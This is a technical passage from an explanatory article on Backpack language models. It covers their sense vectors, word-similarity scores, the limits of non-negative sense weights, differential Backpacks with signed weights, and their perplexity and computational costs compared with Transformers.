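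The comparison with GPT-J, a model 35 times the Backpack's size, is less impressive than it sounds, because an embedding matrix is only the first step of a Transformer and the later layers build up most of the meaning. GPT-J's embeddings scored lower than those of the smaller GPT-2 on three of the four tests, so a model's size is a poor guide to the quality of its embeddings. The 124-million-parameter Transformer is a fairer comparison, because it was trained the same way as the Backpack and has the same design as the Backpack's trunk. The Backpack's minimum scored 0.06 higher than this Transformer on SimLex-999, and sense 12 scored 0.07 higher on WordSim-353.

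Sense vectors can score better than embeddings on word similarity, even though the Backpack computes them only from the token's embedding. The network can't add information about the token, but it can rearrange the information so that cosine similarity captures it. In the small softmax Backpack that Skianis and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, the correlation with WordSim-353 was 0.45 for the raw embeddings and 0.70 for the best sense.

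In 2026, Skianis and colleagues also repeated the tests on the released Backpack-GPT2 and found the same pattern, with the minimum strongest on SimLex-999 and a single sense strongest on RG-65 and WordSim-353. Their values were 0.02 to 0.07 higher, including 0.568 instead of 0.540 for the minimum on SimLex-999. They attributed this to differences in word coverage and to choosing the best sense separately for each test. The choice of sense can't explain the rise in the minimum, which always uses all 16 senses, so word coverage is the more likely reason for that rise.

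Other methods have since beaten all these scores. Ranjan got 0.692 on SimLex-999 and 0.811 on WordSim-353 from commercial text-embedding models by putting a short phrase such as "Represent the semantic concept:" before each word. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, reached 0.776 on SimLex-999 with internal vectors from LLaMA3-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model. They prompted it with example pairs of definitions and words, followed by the definition of the target concept. But these vectors come from running a whole network on a prompt, and can't be edited to change what the model writes next. The Backpack's scores matter mainly as evidence that the sense vectors, which an engineer would edit, contain recognisable information about words.

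### Why the senses specialise

One reason follows from the weighted sum. Suppose senses 1 and 2 were identical for every token. Their joint contribution for a token would be

$$\alpha_1 C(x) + \alpha_2 C(x) = (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)\,C(x)$$

and a single sense with the combined weight could do the same job. The second vector would be wasted. More generally, Hewitt and colleagues argue that senses which are weighted sums of one another amount to a smaller number of senses. Since their Backpacks with fewer senses predicted text worse, training should push the senses apart.

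The experiments support this argument, but it explains only why the senses differ, not why people can name them. Two vectors could each mix "science fiction" with "settled science" in different proportions, which would make them hard to label even though neither was redundant.

One of two conjectures that Hewitt and colleagues offer, but didn't test, is that the sense vectors have coherent roles because a shared network produces them. This network tends to give similar tokens, such as "build" and "construct", similar vectors at the same index. A Backpack that stored every sense vector separately would be a good test, because its roles should be less consistent across tokens if the shared network is responsible.

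The second conjecture is that the trunk learns to distribute its weights in similar ways for senses with similar roles. If the weights for sense 3 usually fall on the most recent token, training will shape sense 3 of every token to predict what comes directly after it. Chen and Kim's observation about sense 3 fits this account but doesn't establish whether the weights or the role came first.

Measurements from other Backpacks suggest that a word's sense vectors don't divide information neatly among themselves. In the differential Backpacks of Skianis and colleagues, the average cosine between two sense vectors of the same word is 0.14, so the vectors are far from being copies. Yet several senses can encode information about relatedness. In the 16-sense softmax Backpack, six senses had correlations above 0.6 with the WordSim-353 relatedness ratings, and in the differential version nine did.

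These two findings are compatible because the similarity test compares different words' vectors for the same sense. If the same 90-degree rotation turned every word's sense 1 vector into its sense 2 vector, both senses would rank all word pairs identically. The two vectors would still raise the scores of different next tokens, so both could be useful for prediction. A high similarity score therefore doesn't mean that a sense specialises in similarity.

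### Why these are not dictionary senses

Training divides a word into senses by what helps to predict other tokens, not by meaning as a dictionary does. "Science" has no separate meaning for "science fiction", but the phrase is common enough that a vector that makes "fiction" more likely is useful. Every token also gets the same number of senses, whether it is "the", a comma or a word with many dictionary meanings. Hewitt and colleagues say that their senses don't match the traditional ones. In a softmax Backpack, Skianis and colleagues found that the two senses most specific to "rock" each mixed geology with music.

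Chen and Kim found something closer to dictionary meanings in the attributions, but not in the vectors. They took 500 Wikipedia sentences containing "black" and considered 1,000 common tokens as alternatives to it. For each alternative, they computed how much each sense of each context token favoured "black" instead, then grouped alternatives with similar patterns. For sense 0, "white" was in a group with "American", "British" and "European", as a description of people. For sense 1, its group included "Red", as a colour. Grouping tokens by the sense vectors alone put "white" with "black", "Black" and "White" for both senses. The difference between the two meanings came from the surrounding words and the weights on their senses.

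Pieces of words are harder to interpret than whole words. A piece such as "ig" can occur in many unrelated words, and it has the same 16 sense vectors in all of them. The trunk can infer from context which word the piece is in, but this affects only the sense weights. A word that the tokenizer splits also has no sense vectors for the whole word. For the similarity tests, Hewitt and colleagues averaged the vectors of the word's pieces. The average is enough to compute cosine similarity, but it doesn't give an engineer a single place to edit the word, and changing the vectors of one piece would affect every other word that contains it. Hewitt and colleagues expected this to be a bigger obstacle in languages whose words change form more than English words do.

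## What non-negative weights cannot express, and what signed weights add

A common worry about Backpacks is that adding vectors can't handle negation. Suppose the text so far is "The coffee is not hot. It is". The sense vectors of "hot" are the same as in "The coffee is hot", so some of them presumably still raise the score of "steaming". The sense vectors of "not" can lower the scores of certain tokens, but they are the same before every adjective, so they can't specifically lower the scores that "hot" raises.

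Hewitt and colleagues replied in 2023 that the trunk could detect the negation and change the weights, as long as the context contained the right "building blocks". For example, one sense of "hot" might make "cold" more likely, because the two words often appear together, and the trunk could give that sense more weight. They also argued that if a model has at least $d$ independent sense vectors, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, a sufficiently complex trunk could use them as a basis to build any $d$-dimensional vector. They offered this only as a possibility, and wrote that they didn't know whether Backpacks are as expressive as Transformers.

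### What weighted averages can reach

A model can use vectors as a basis only if it can access all of them and multiply each by any number, including negative numbers. A softmax Backpack can do neither, because each prediction can use only the sense vectors of tokens in the context, and the weights are never negative and sum to one for each sense.

With two tokens in the context, any weights for sense 1 give a point on the line segment between the two tokens' sense 1 vectors. With three tokens, the point lies in a triangle. The general name for this shape, the set of all weighted averages of some vectors, is their convex hull. The Backpack takes one point from each sense's hull and adds them up:

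$$o_i \in \text{conv}(S_1) + \text{conv}(S_2) + \dots + \text{conv}(S_k)$$

Here $S_\ell$ is the set of sense $\ell$ vectors of the tokens in the context. With a single token of context, each hull is a point, so the trunk can't affect the prediction. Each new token adds at most 16 dimensions to the reachable region, one per sense, so after ten different tokens the region covers at most 144 of the 768 dimensions. It can't cover all 768 until the context contains 49 different tokens, and even then it is bounded. The basis argument therefore fails for softmax Backpacks, though they may still predict well, since a good prediction only requires one suitable vector in the region.

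*Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* (Richter and Wattenhofer, 2020) had described the same restriction in ordinary attention heads and proved that no weighted average of this kind can represent "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. On one of the paper's synthetic tasks, models with softmax attention learned under a narrower range of training settings than models without this restriction. *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* (2026) points out that a softmax head also can't easily output nothing. In a Backpack, sense 10 contributes little or nothing to a prediction only if the available sense 10 vectors are close to zero or happen to cancel out.

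A softmax Backpack's weights can't be negative, but a sense vector's scores can, so a sense can still make a token less likely, as sense 5 of "the" does with plural verbs. The trunk can't subtract a sense to reverse its effect on each token. When Chen and Kim multiplied sense 5 of "the" by −0.5 to make plural verbs more likely, they used a weight that the trunk can't produce. To get the same effect, the trunk would need another sense vector in the context that points in roughly the opposite direction.

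Ordinary Transformers also use softmax in their attention heads, but they can work around its non-negative weights. A head multiplies its weighted average by further matrices, which can reverse its sign, and later layers can process the result again. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Transformer V2*, note that two heads could together perform a subtraction if their output matrices were exact negatives of each other. They assume that training rarely finds this solution, because two separate matrices would have to converge to exact opposites. A Backpack, by contrast, applies only the output matrix after the sum.

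### Subtracting one set of weights from another

The differential Backpack of Skianis and colleagues computes two sets of attention weights for each sense and subtracts one from the other:

$$A^{\ell} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_1K_1^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right) - \lambda_\ell\, \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_2K_2^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Each of the two softmax maps has its own queries and keys of length $d_h$, which the model computes from the trunk's vectors. The learned number $\lambda_\ell$ sets the strength of the subtraction for sense $\ell$ and doesn't change with the text.

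Suppose the context has two tokens and $\lambda$ is 0.8. If the first map gives them 0.7 and 0.3 and the second gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the sense weights are

$$0.7 - 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.62 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3 - 0.8 \times 0.9 = -0.42$$

These weights sum to 0.2, and any other values in the two maps would give the same total, because each map sums to one. In general, the weights for a sense sum to $1-\lambda_\ell$. The trunk still cannot vary the weights in a one-token context, because each sense has only one weight, which equals $1-\lambda_\ell$.

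The formula comes from *Differential Transformer* (2024), which used it inside the attention layers of a Transformer to cancel noise. If both maps give some weight to irrelevant parts of the text, the subtraction removes what they have in common. In one test, models had to retrieve two of six facts hidden in a text of about 4,000 tokens. A differential model with 3 billion parameters had an accuracy of 0.85, compared with 0.55 for an ordinary Transformer.

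Skianis and colleagues moved the subtraction to the sense weights and left the trunk's attention unchanged. They also dropped the step in the 2024 design that rescales the result, so the attributions are still exact.

With $\lambda = 1$, the weights would always sum to zero, and a Backpack would have no information after a single token. *ZeroS* (2026) makes attention weights sum to zero by subtracting their average from each. This removes the plain average of the values from the head's output, but other heads or later layers can restore it. A Backpack has no later layers between the sum and the logits, so it would have to rely on its other senses to restore the average.

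### A target outside the hull

Skianis and colleagues proved two propositions about what the subtraction adds. One describes exactly which weights are possible. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, a differential Backpack can produce a set of weights for a sense, or come arbitrarily close to it, if and only if

- the weights sum to $1-\lambda$, and
- the negative weights add up to no more than $\lambda$ in size.

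Some sets of weights have the right total and lie between $-\lambda$ and 1, but the model still can't produce them. With $\lambda = 0.8$, for example, the weights 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −0.8 have the required total of 0.2, but the model can't produce them because the negative weights add up to −1.6.

For two tokens, when the weights are divided by their total, a softmax Backpack can reach only the segment between the two sense vectors. A differential Backpack can also go past either end by up to $\lambda/(1-\lambda)$ times the segment's length, which is half its length at $\lambda = 1/3$.

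The other proposition turns this into a task that a softmax Backpack with one sense per token can't solve. Let $u$ and $v$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1. The model must output $u$ when the context is one particular token, $v$ when it is another, and $1.5u - 0.5v$ when it contains both. In the softmax model, the single-token outputs are the sense vectors themselves, so these must be $u$ and $v$. With both tokens present, the output is $\alpha u + (1-\alpha)v$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and its squared distance from the target is

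$$(1.5-\alpha)^2 + \big(-0.5-(1-\alpha)\big)^2 = 2(1.5-\alpha)^2$$

The smallest value is 0.5, at $\alpha = 1$. The closest a softmax model can come is to ignore the second token.

A differential model with $\lambda = 1/3$ can solve the task. A single token has a weight of $2/3$, so its sense vectors must be $1.5u$ and $1.5v$ to give the right outputs. When both tokens are present, the first map can put all its weight on one and the second map all its weight on the other. The weights are then 1 and $-1/3$, and the output is

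$$1 \times 1.5u - \tfrac{1}{3} \times 1.5v = 1.5u - 0.5v$$

With a smaller $\lambda$, the negative weight can't be large enough to reach the target, but a larger $\lambda$ still works if the model spreads its weights more evenly.

Skianis and colleagues then trained small Backpacks on a version of this task with six tokens. They measured the error in the summed vector $o$ rather than in the logits. In an earlier version that used the logits, both models succeeded, because a model could give the right token the highest score just by making its vector longer. The squared errors on the two-token outputs were:

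| Senses per token | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax Backpack | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.002 |
| Differential Backpack | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.005 |

The error for one sense is 0.275 instead of 0.5 because the proposition requires exact single-token outputs, whereas training only penalised errors in them. A small error on single tokens could therefore reduce the softmax model's error on pairs. Its best solution uses a sense vector of $1.25u_i$ for token $i$, minus 0.05 times each of the other five directions. This gives an error of 0.075 on single tokens and 0.275 on pairs, a total of 0.35. In the differential model, $\lambda$ rose to about 0.81, well above the required 1/3.

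With two senses, a softmax Backpack could in principle solve the task. If sense 1 of each token is $1.5u_i$ and sense 2 is $-0.5u_i$, a single token gives $u_i$. For a pair, the trunk can put all the weight for sense 1 on one token and all the weight for sense 2 on the other. Training didn't find this solution. As the number of senses grew, training found better ways to make them cancel each other, and with 16 senses both models solved the task.

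Most Backpacks have 16 senses, so this result alone gives little reason to expect signed weights to help in practice. But language is a much harder test than six tokens. To imitate subtraction, a softmax Backpack would need suitable opposing vectors for a whole vocabulary, and the senses it used for this would be less available for other uses.

### Perplexity and what causes the improvement

On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the softmax Backpack had a perplexity of 24.60 and the differential Backpack 23.52, each averaged over three training runs. Both models had about 70 million parameters and 16 senses, and were trained the same way. The difference of 1.08 is nine times the softmax model's standard deviation between runs. The differential Backpack closes about a third of the gap between the softmax Backpack and an ordinary Transformer of the same size, although the relative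 gain shrinks in larger models.

The differential Backpack has two attention maps, a different total weight and negative weights, unlike the original. Skianis and colleagues trained further models to separate the effects of these changes. One adds the two maps instead of subtracting one from the other. Another has a single map and multiplies its weights by a learned positive factor for each sense, so they no longer sum to one. A third keeps the differential design but fixes $\lambda$ at zero.

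They also tried Cog Attention, another method of producing negative weights, from *More Expressive Attention with Negative Weights* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2024). It applies a softmax to the absolute values of the query-key products and then gives each weight the sign of its product. The weights' absolute values therefore sum to one, but the sum of the signed weights varies with the text.

| Sense weights | Perplexity | Share of the improvement | Negative share of total weight |
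|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 24.60 | – | 0 |
| Two maps added | 24.30 | 28% | 0 |
| One map, scaled | 24.51 | 9% | 0 |
| Differential, $\lambda$ fixed at 0 | 24.55 | 5% | 0 |
| Cog Attention | 24.72 | −11% | 0.39 |
| Differential | 23.52 | 100% | 0.45 |

Skianis and colleagues trained each control only once, so differences of about 0.1 could be due to chance. Even so, no model without negative weights recovered more than 28% of the improvement, and the researchers attribute the remaining three-quarters or so to the signed weights.

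The Cog Attention result complicates this conclusion, because almost as much of its weight is negative and it gained nothing. Removing the softmax, so that the weights could be any real numbers, raised perplexity to 26.67. Negative weights evidently help only in the right form. Skianis and colleagues point to the subtraction of two maps with a positive total weight, but another of their results suggests that the total needn't be positive. With only four senses per token, the average $\lambda$ rose to 1.03, and for one sense it reached 2.15. A sense with $\lambda$ above 1 has a negative total weight, so it mostly subtracts from the prediction. When they forced $\lambda$ to stay below 1, perplexity rose from 33.30 to 33.62. Perhaps the total matters only in being the same in every context, whatever its sign, but none of the controls tests this separately.

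On the synthetic task, the improvement disappeared as the number of senses grew. It persisted in shorter training runs on WikiText-103, where the differential Backpack's perplexity was 3.8% lower with 4 senses, 5.0% lower with 16 and 3.4% lower with 64. The propositions prove that softmax weights rule out some outputs, but they don't show how much this hurts performance on real text. Skianis and colleagues suggest that the model also needs enough senses for the negative weights to act on.

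They argue that a Transformer should benefit much less because it already has other ways to subtract. In their small Transformers, differential attention made almost no difference, and adding it to the trunk of a differential Backpack raised perplexity to 24.78. Results from larger models fit this argument less well. *Differential Transformer* estimated that a differential model with 6.8 billion parameters matches an ordinary one with 11 billion, and Ye and colleagues found lower prediction errors in later models trained on around a trillion tokens. Transformers may be able to subtract without negative attention weights but learn to do so more easily with them.

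### The river sense of "bank" and the two kinds of "rock"

Skianis and colleagues illustrate the negative weights with the word "bank". They picked a sense related to finance, with high scores for "subsidiary", "mint" and "Treasury", and one related to rivers, with high scores for "River" and "rivers". Then they recorded the weight each sense received at the position of "bank" in a sentence about a river and in a sentence about money.

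| Model and sense of "bank" | River sentence | Financial sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Differential, finance | +0.33 | +0.46 |
| Differential, river | −0.10 | −0.50 |
| Softmax, finance | +0.09 | +0.36 |
| Softmax, river | +0.07 | +0.06 |

In the financial sentence, the differential Backpack subtracts half of the river sense, which lowers the scores of "River" and "rivers". The softmax Backpack can only reduce the sense's weight towards zero, and it hardly does so. In the river sentence, however, the differential model still gives the river sense a slightly negative weight and the finance sense a clearly positive one. The weights move in the expected directions between the two sentences, but the model doesn't simply add the right meaning and subtract the wrong one.

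The sense vectors also changed. The softmax Backpack mixes geology with music in its main senses of "rock", while the differential Backpack has one sense with "Rocks" and "canyon" and another with "garage", "punk", "gig" and "pop". This is the opposite of what one might expect, since a softmax Backpack can't subtract the unwanted part of a vector's meaning and so would seem to need cleaner senses.

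With signed weights, more senses also reflect human judgements of how related two words are. In a Backpack with 64 senses, 37 correlated above 0.6 with the WordSim-353 ratings, compared with 8 in the softmax version. The best single sense's correlation rose only slightly, from 0.72 to 0.74.

A larger difference appeared when Skianis and colleagues compared whole sentences. They averaged the summed vectors $o$ over each sentence and measured the cosine similarity of the averages, without further training. On STS-B, a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity, the correlation with the ratings was 0.372 for the softmax Backpack, 0.422 for Cog Attention and 0.495 for the differential Backpack. The differential model had a smaller lead at both larger sizes.

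One possible but untested explanation is that the subtraction removes some of what all sentences have in common. Two averages of many vectors can have a high cosine similarity just because they share a large component, which hides differences in meaning.

The sum became slightly worse at representing grammar. A simple classifier that read parts of speech from it was correct for 81.5% of words with the differential Backpack and 84.4% with the softmax one. In classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the differential Backpack scored 73.1% and the softmax one 71.8%, a difference within the margin of error.

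### What the negative weights do in ordinary text

Every sense in the differential Backpack has positive weights in some places and negative weights in others. Negative weights make up 45% of the model's total absolute weight, and their share ranges from 26% to 61% depending on the sense.

Signed weights make some edits to sense vectors less predictable. Raising the score a sense vector gives "he" can never lower the logit of "he" in a softmax Backpack, but in a differential Backpack it does so wherever that sense's weight is negative. Scaling a vector down is more predictable, since halving it halves its contribution whatever the sign of the weight. Signed weights also allow an edit that reverses a sense's contribution instead of just removing it. Skianis and colleagues tried this reversal as a way to reduce gender bias.

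The subtraction made the weights less concentrated. About 49% of them were smaller than 0.001 in size, compared with 66% in the softmax Backpack. This suggests that the subtraction does not work mainly by cancelling noise, which would be expected to leave most weights near zero. Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, had also found less concentrated weights in most layers of a differential Transformer. They concluded that the benefit comes partly from negative weights, which let a head treat a token as evidence against something instead of ignoring it, and partly from heads that duplicate each other less.

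To test how much a trained differential Backpack relies on its negative weights, Skianis and colleagues removed them without retraining. They either set all negative weights to zero or dropped the second map, and rescaled the remaining weights to keep the same total. Perplexity rose from 23.5 to 350. Most of this increase arose because the sense vectors and the first map had been trained together with the subtraction and didn't work without it. A Backpack trained without negative weights is only about one point worse than the differential one.

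The same experiment provides the best evidence that the negative weights don't mainly suppress wrong meanings, although the "bank" example suggests they do. If they did, removing them should hurt predictions most after words with many meanings. Skianis and colleagues counted each word's meanings in WordNet, a lexical database. Removing the weights lowered log-probability by an average of 2.45 nats after words with one meaning and 2.24 nats after words with eight or more. The loss was larger, 3.0 to 3.3 nats, after punctuation, pieces of words and other tokens that aren't in WordNet. As a proportion of the model's original prediction error, the loss was about the same after words with few meanings as after words with many.

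The Word-in-Context test asks whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences, and guessing gives 50%. Several ways of comparing the two occurrences, based on the sense weights or the summed vectors, all scored between 53% and 58%. Neither type of Backpack was reliably better. The trunk's vectors, which are computed from the whole context up to the word, scored only 56% to 58%, so models of this size may be too weak for the test to reveal a difference.

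Two smaller results leave open the possibility that negative weights help tell meanings apart. When Skianis and colleagues grouped occurrences of ambiguous words by their summed vectors, the groups matched the labelled meanings slightly better with the differential Backpack, scoring 0.174 compared with 0.151 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance). On the Word-in-Context test, the negative weights alone gave 54.2% accuracy in the 70-million-parameter model and 55.3% in a 170-million-parameter model. With 638 sentence pairs, these are 2.1 and 2.7 standard errors above chance.

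## What the architecture costs in accuracy, computation and scale

Whether a Backpack predicts text as well as a Transformer depends on the Transformer's size. In 2023, Hewitt and colleagues compared each Backpack with a Transformer the size of its trunk, so the Backpack had extra parameters for its senses. Their largest Backpack roughly tied with its Transformer. In 2026, Skianis and colleagues compared models with the same total number of parameters, which left the Backpack with a smaller trunk, and their Backpacks did clearly worse than the Transformers.

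### Adding senses to a trunk of fixed size

Hewitt and colleagues trained three pairs of models on 52 billion tokens of OpenWebText each, about five passes through the collection. They tested the models on held-out OpenWebText, Wikipedia articles from Wikitext, LAMBADA and BLiMP. LAMBADA consists of passages whose last word is hard to guess without reading the whole passage. BLiMP contains pairs of nearly identical English sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

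| Model | Parameters | OpenWebText perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Wikitext perplexity | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 6 blocks | 30 million | 34.4 | 21.3% | 79.5 | 77.8% |
| Backpack, same trunk | 40 million | 31.5 | 24.7% | 71.5 | 75.6% |
| Transformer, 8 blocks | 70 million | 24.5 | 29.7% | 52.8 | 80.4% |
| Backpack, same trunk | 100 million | 23.5 | 31.6% | 49.0 | 76.2% |
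| Transformer, 12 blocks | 124 million | 20.2 | 34.9% | 42.2 | 81.9% |
| Backpack, same trunk | 170 million | 20.1 | 37.5% | 40.9 | 76.3% |

The largest Backpack has 37% more parameters than the Transformer it was compared with and almost the same perplexity on OpenWebText. It did better on LAMBADA and Wikitext but much worse on grammar, a pattern that Hewitt and colleagues called curious but didn't explain. It may do better on LAMBADA because the missing word has often appeared earlier in the passage, and a Backpack can raise that word's score directly through the word's own sense vectors. Grammar may be harder because the trunk often has to express it indirectly. In "the authors laugh and smile", for example, the trunk signals the plural partly by reweighting the senses of "the". Nobody has tested either explanation.

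The trends across the three sizes are less encouraging than the tie at the largest size. The Backpack's perplexity lead on OpenWebText shrinks from 2.9 points to 1.0 and then 0.1, although it has 33% to 43% more parameters than the Transformer in every pair. Its deficit on BLiMP grows from 2.2 percentage points to 4.2 and then 5.6. The Backpacks hardly improved on BLiMP as they grew, even though their perplexity fell by more than a third. If these trends continued, a larger Backpack would do worse on both measures than a Transformer the size of its trunk.

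Three model sizes are not much to extrapolate from, and Hewitt and colleagues trained only one model of each type at the largest size. Skianis and colleagues trained three softmax Backpacks of about 170 million parameters on OpenWebText, and the standard deviation of their perplexities was 0.13. A difference of 0.1 between two single runs is therefore too small to distinguish from random variation.

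The extra parameters also slow the model down. On one A100 graphics processor, a forward pass took about 1.4 times as long for a Backpack as for a Transformer the size of its trunk, at all three sizes. The number of multiplications increases by about the same ratio, and most of the extra ones are in the network that computes the sense vectors. Hewitt and colleagues report no separate timing for a model that looks up stored sense vectors instead. The Backpacks also took longer to converge during training.

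### The number of senses

Hewitt and colleagues varied the number of senses in Backpacks with an 8-block trunk of 72.7 million parameters. They trained these models for 50,000 steps, half as many as for the models above, and used a narrower sense network.

| Senses per token | Total parameters | OpenWebText perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3 million | 38.5 |
| 4 | 75.6 million | 29.3 |
| 16 | 80.5 million | 26.0 |
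| 64 | 100.2 million | 24.0 |

The total number of parameters rises with the number of senses, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the senses. But going from one sense to four adds only 1.3 million parameters and lowers perplexity by more than 9 points, a drop that the extra parameters alone can't plausibly explain. With one sense, every prediction comes from a weighted average of one vector per token in the context, and the trunk can't use one part of a word's vector without the rest.

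Going from 16 senses to 64 lowers perplexity by 2.0 points but also makes the model about a quarter larger, so the gain is harder to interpret. A deeper trunk might have used those 20 million parameters better. Still, the 64-sense Backpack reached a perplexity of 24.0 in 50,000 steps, while the Transformer with the same trunk reached 24.5 in 100,000.

In short runs on WikiText-103, Skianis and colleagues also found that the softmax Backpack's perplexity fell as the number of senses increased, from 34.6 with 4 senses to 30.4 with 16 and 28.0 with 64. They suggest varying the depth of the trunk and the size of the sense network together to find how best to divide a fixed number of parameters between them.

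### Dividing a fixed number of parameters

If a model's total size is fixed, the parameters for the senses have to come from another part of it. Skianis and colleagues took them from the trunk by using fewer blocks. At 70 million parameters, their Transformer has 14 blocks, while their Backpacks have 8 blocks and 16 senses. At 350 million, the Transformer has 24 blocks and the Backpacks have 18.

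| Size and training text | Transformer | Softmax Backpack | Differential Backpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million, WikiText-103 | 21.09 | 24.60 | 23.52 |
| 170 million, OpenWebText | none trained | 23.84 | 23.15 |
| 350 million, OpenWebText | 18.02 | 20.48 | 19.96 |

The softmax Backpack's perplexity is 17% higher than the Transformer's at the smaller size and 14% higher at the larger one. Skianis and colleagues trained each Transformer only once. But the gap at 70 million parameters is 3.51 points, about 30 times the standard deviation between runs of the softmax Backpack, so variation between runs doesn't explain it.

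To find out where the gap comes from, another Transformer was trained with only 8 blocks, the depth of the Backpack's trunk. It has 51 million parameters and a perplexity of 23.38. Removing six blocks from the Transformer raises perplexity by 2.29 points, which is nearly all of the differential Backpack's 2.43-point gap and about two-thirds of the softmax Backpack's, so most of the gap comes from losing the layers that the sense network displaced.

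However, the 8-block Transformer is smaller than the Backpacks. The differential Backpack has about 19 million more parameters and still predicts slightly worse, by 0.14 points. Extra Transformer blocks with that many parameters would have improved predictions by more than 2 points, but the sense vectors improved them only enough to roughly offset the accuracy lost to the weighted sum.

The softmax Backpack does worse than the 8-block Transformer by 1.22 points, which seems to contradict the 2023 results, where a Backpack with an 8-block trunk beat the Transformer of the same depth by 1.0 point. The two studies used different text and slightly different model widths, but the most likely reason is the length of training. Skianis and colleagues trained their 70-million-parameter models on about 1.3 billion tokens, a fortieth of what Hewitt and colleagues used. A short run puts Backpacks at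 a disadvantage if they converge more slowly than Transformers.

The 170-million-parameter softmax Backpack was still undertrained after 13.1 billion tokens. It scored 23.84, while the released Backpack-GPT2, which is the same size and had about four times as much training, scored 19.6 when Skianis and colleagues evaluated it. A Transformer would also have improved with more training, so these figures don't show how large the gap would be after longer training. Nobody has published a comparison at equal total size with as much training as the 2023 models had.

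### Costs beyond perplexity

Skianis and colleagues also ran their tests of parts of speech, film reviews and sentence similarity on the Transformers, using the vector $h$ instead of the sum $o$.

| Model, 70 million parameters unless noted | Parts of speech | Film reviews | Sentence similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 14 blocks | 85.9% | 75.3% | 0.488 |
| Transformer, 8 blocks (51 million) | 86.0% | 74.4% | 0.484 |
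| Softmax Backpack | 84.4% | 71.8% | 0.372 |
| Differential Backpack | 81.5% | 73.1% | 0.495 |

The 8-block Transformer did about as well as the 14-block one on all three tests, despite its much higher perplexity, so lost depth doesn't explain the softmax Backpack's low score for sentence similarity. The differential Backpack's much higher score suggests that the softmax model's non-negative weights are responsible. At 350 million parameters, the differential Backpack scored 0.539 for similarity, above the softmax Backpack's 0.476 but still below the Transformer's 0.572.

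### Other ways to combine the senses

The comparison with the 8-block Transformer gives an indirect estimate of how much accuracy the plain weighted sum loses. Skianis and colleagues measured this more directly by relaxing the sum. They added a small feed-forward network that processes the summed vector at each position and adds its output to that vector, so the logits are no longer a linear function of the senses. They also tried one-hot selection, in which each sense takes its vector from a single token in the context instead of averaging over several. The logits stay linear with one-hot selection and with the unconstrained weights, which are the query-key scores without a softmax.

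| Combination rule | Perplexity | Exact attributions |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot selection | 31.58 | yes |
| Unconstrained weights | 26.67 | yes |
| Softmax | 24.60 | yes |
| Softmax, then nonlinear layer | 23.97 | no |
| Differential | 23.52 | yes |
| Differential, then nonlinear layer | 23.09 | no |

The nonlinear layer improves the differential Backpack by 0.43 points and the softmax Backpack by 0.63 points, in each case 18% of the model's gap to the 14-block Transformer. Switching from softmax to differential weights helps more than adding the nonlinear layer and keeps the attributions exact.

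With the nonlinear layer, the sum of the senses' contributions differs from the logits by about two-thirds of their size. When Skianis and colleagues removed the ten largest contributions one at a time, the typical attribution was wrong by 44% to 48%. The predicted and actual changes still had a correlation of about 0.8, so an engineer could use the ranking to find important senses but not to calculate the effect of an edit. The layer raised the differential Backpack's part-of-speech accuracy from 81.5% to 83.8% but made no clear difference on the other two tests.

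The 18% figure depends on the choice of layer. The layer tested processes each position separately, so it can't gather more information from the context. A larger network after the sum might gain more, but with enough layers the model would become an ordinary Transformer again. The experiment shows that a modest amount of nonlinearity helps little, which is what matters in practice to someone deciding whether to keep exact attributions.

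One-hot selection has the worst perplexity but gives the simplest explanations. With 16 senses, each prediction is the sum of only 16 contributions, whereas a softmax Backpack can have thousands. Keeping only the ten largest contributions to the correct token raised its log-probability by 0.27 nats, because some of the six discarded contributions had lowered it. The same test on the softmax Backpack lowered the log-probability by 1.4 nats. One-hot selection's perplexity is 7 points higher than softmax's, which shows that a sense usually needs to draw on several tokens.

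Skianis and colleagues conclude from the poor result for unconstrained weights that some constraint makes the model easier to train. The removal tests suggest a more specific problem, which is that the unconstrained model spread its predictions over many small contributions. Removing its ten largest contributions lowered the log-probability of the correct token by only 1.1 nats, compared with 3.5 for softmax, and keeping only those ten lowered it by 4.9. A softmax turns fairly low scores into weights near zero, which makes it easy to ignore most of the text. Without it, a token has almost no influence only if its raw score is close to zero.

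### The differential Backpack's lead at larger sizes

The differential Backpack has lower perplexity than the softmax one, but the difference shrinks as the models grow, from 1.08 points at 70 million parameters (4.4% of the softmax model's perplexity) to 0.70 at 170 million (2.9%) and 0.52 at 350 million (2.5%). It also closes less of the gap between the softmax Backpack and a Transformer of equal size, falling from 31% to 21%.

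It isn't clear how much of this decline comes from size. The smallest models were trained on Wikipedia, and the other two sizes on ten times as many tokens from OpenWebText, so the dataset and the amount of training both change along with the size between 70 and 170 million parameters. Only the size changes between 170 and 350 million, but the decline there is small enough to be due to chance. Skianis and colleagues trained each Backpack three times at the two smaller sizes and only once at the largest. The share of negative weights didn't decline, staying at 42% to 45% of the total absolute weight at every size.

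The subtraction increases the parameter count by less than 1% but slows training by 12% to 16% compared with the softmax Backpack. The slowdown is larger than the extra operations alone would cause, because the sense layer moves a lot of data. Each head in an ordinary attention layer processes only a small part of a token's vector, whereas a Backpack has 16 full-length sense vectors for every token, and the differential version makes two passes over all of them.

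Compared with a Transformer of the same total size, the softmax Backpack trains 7% slower at 70 million parameters and 4% slower at 350 million. The differential Backpack trains 22% and 15% slower at those sizes. These gaps are much smaller than the 40% in the 2023 timings, mainly because the Transformer here has six more blocks than the Backpack's trunk.

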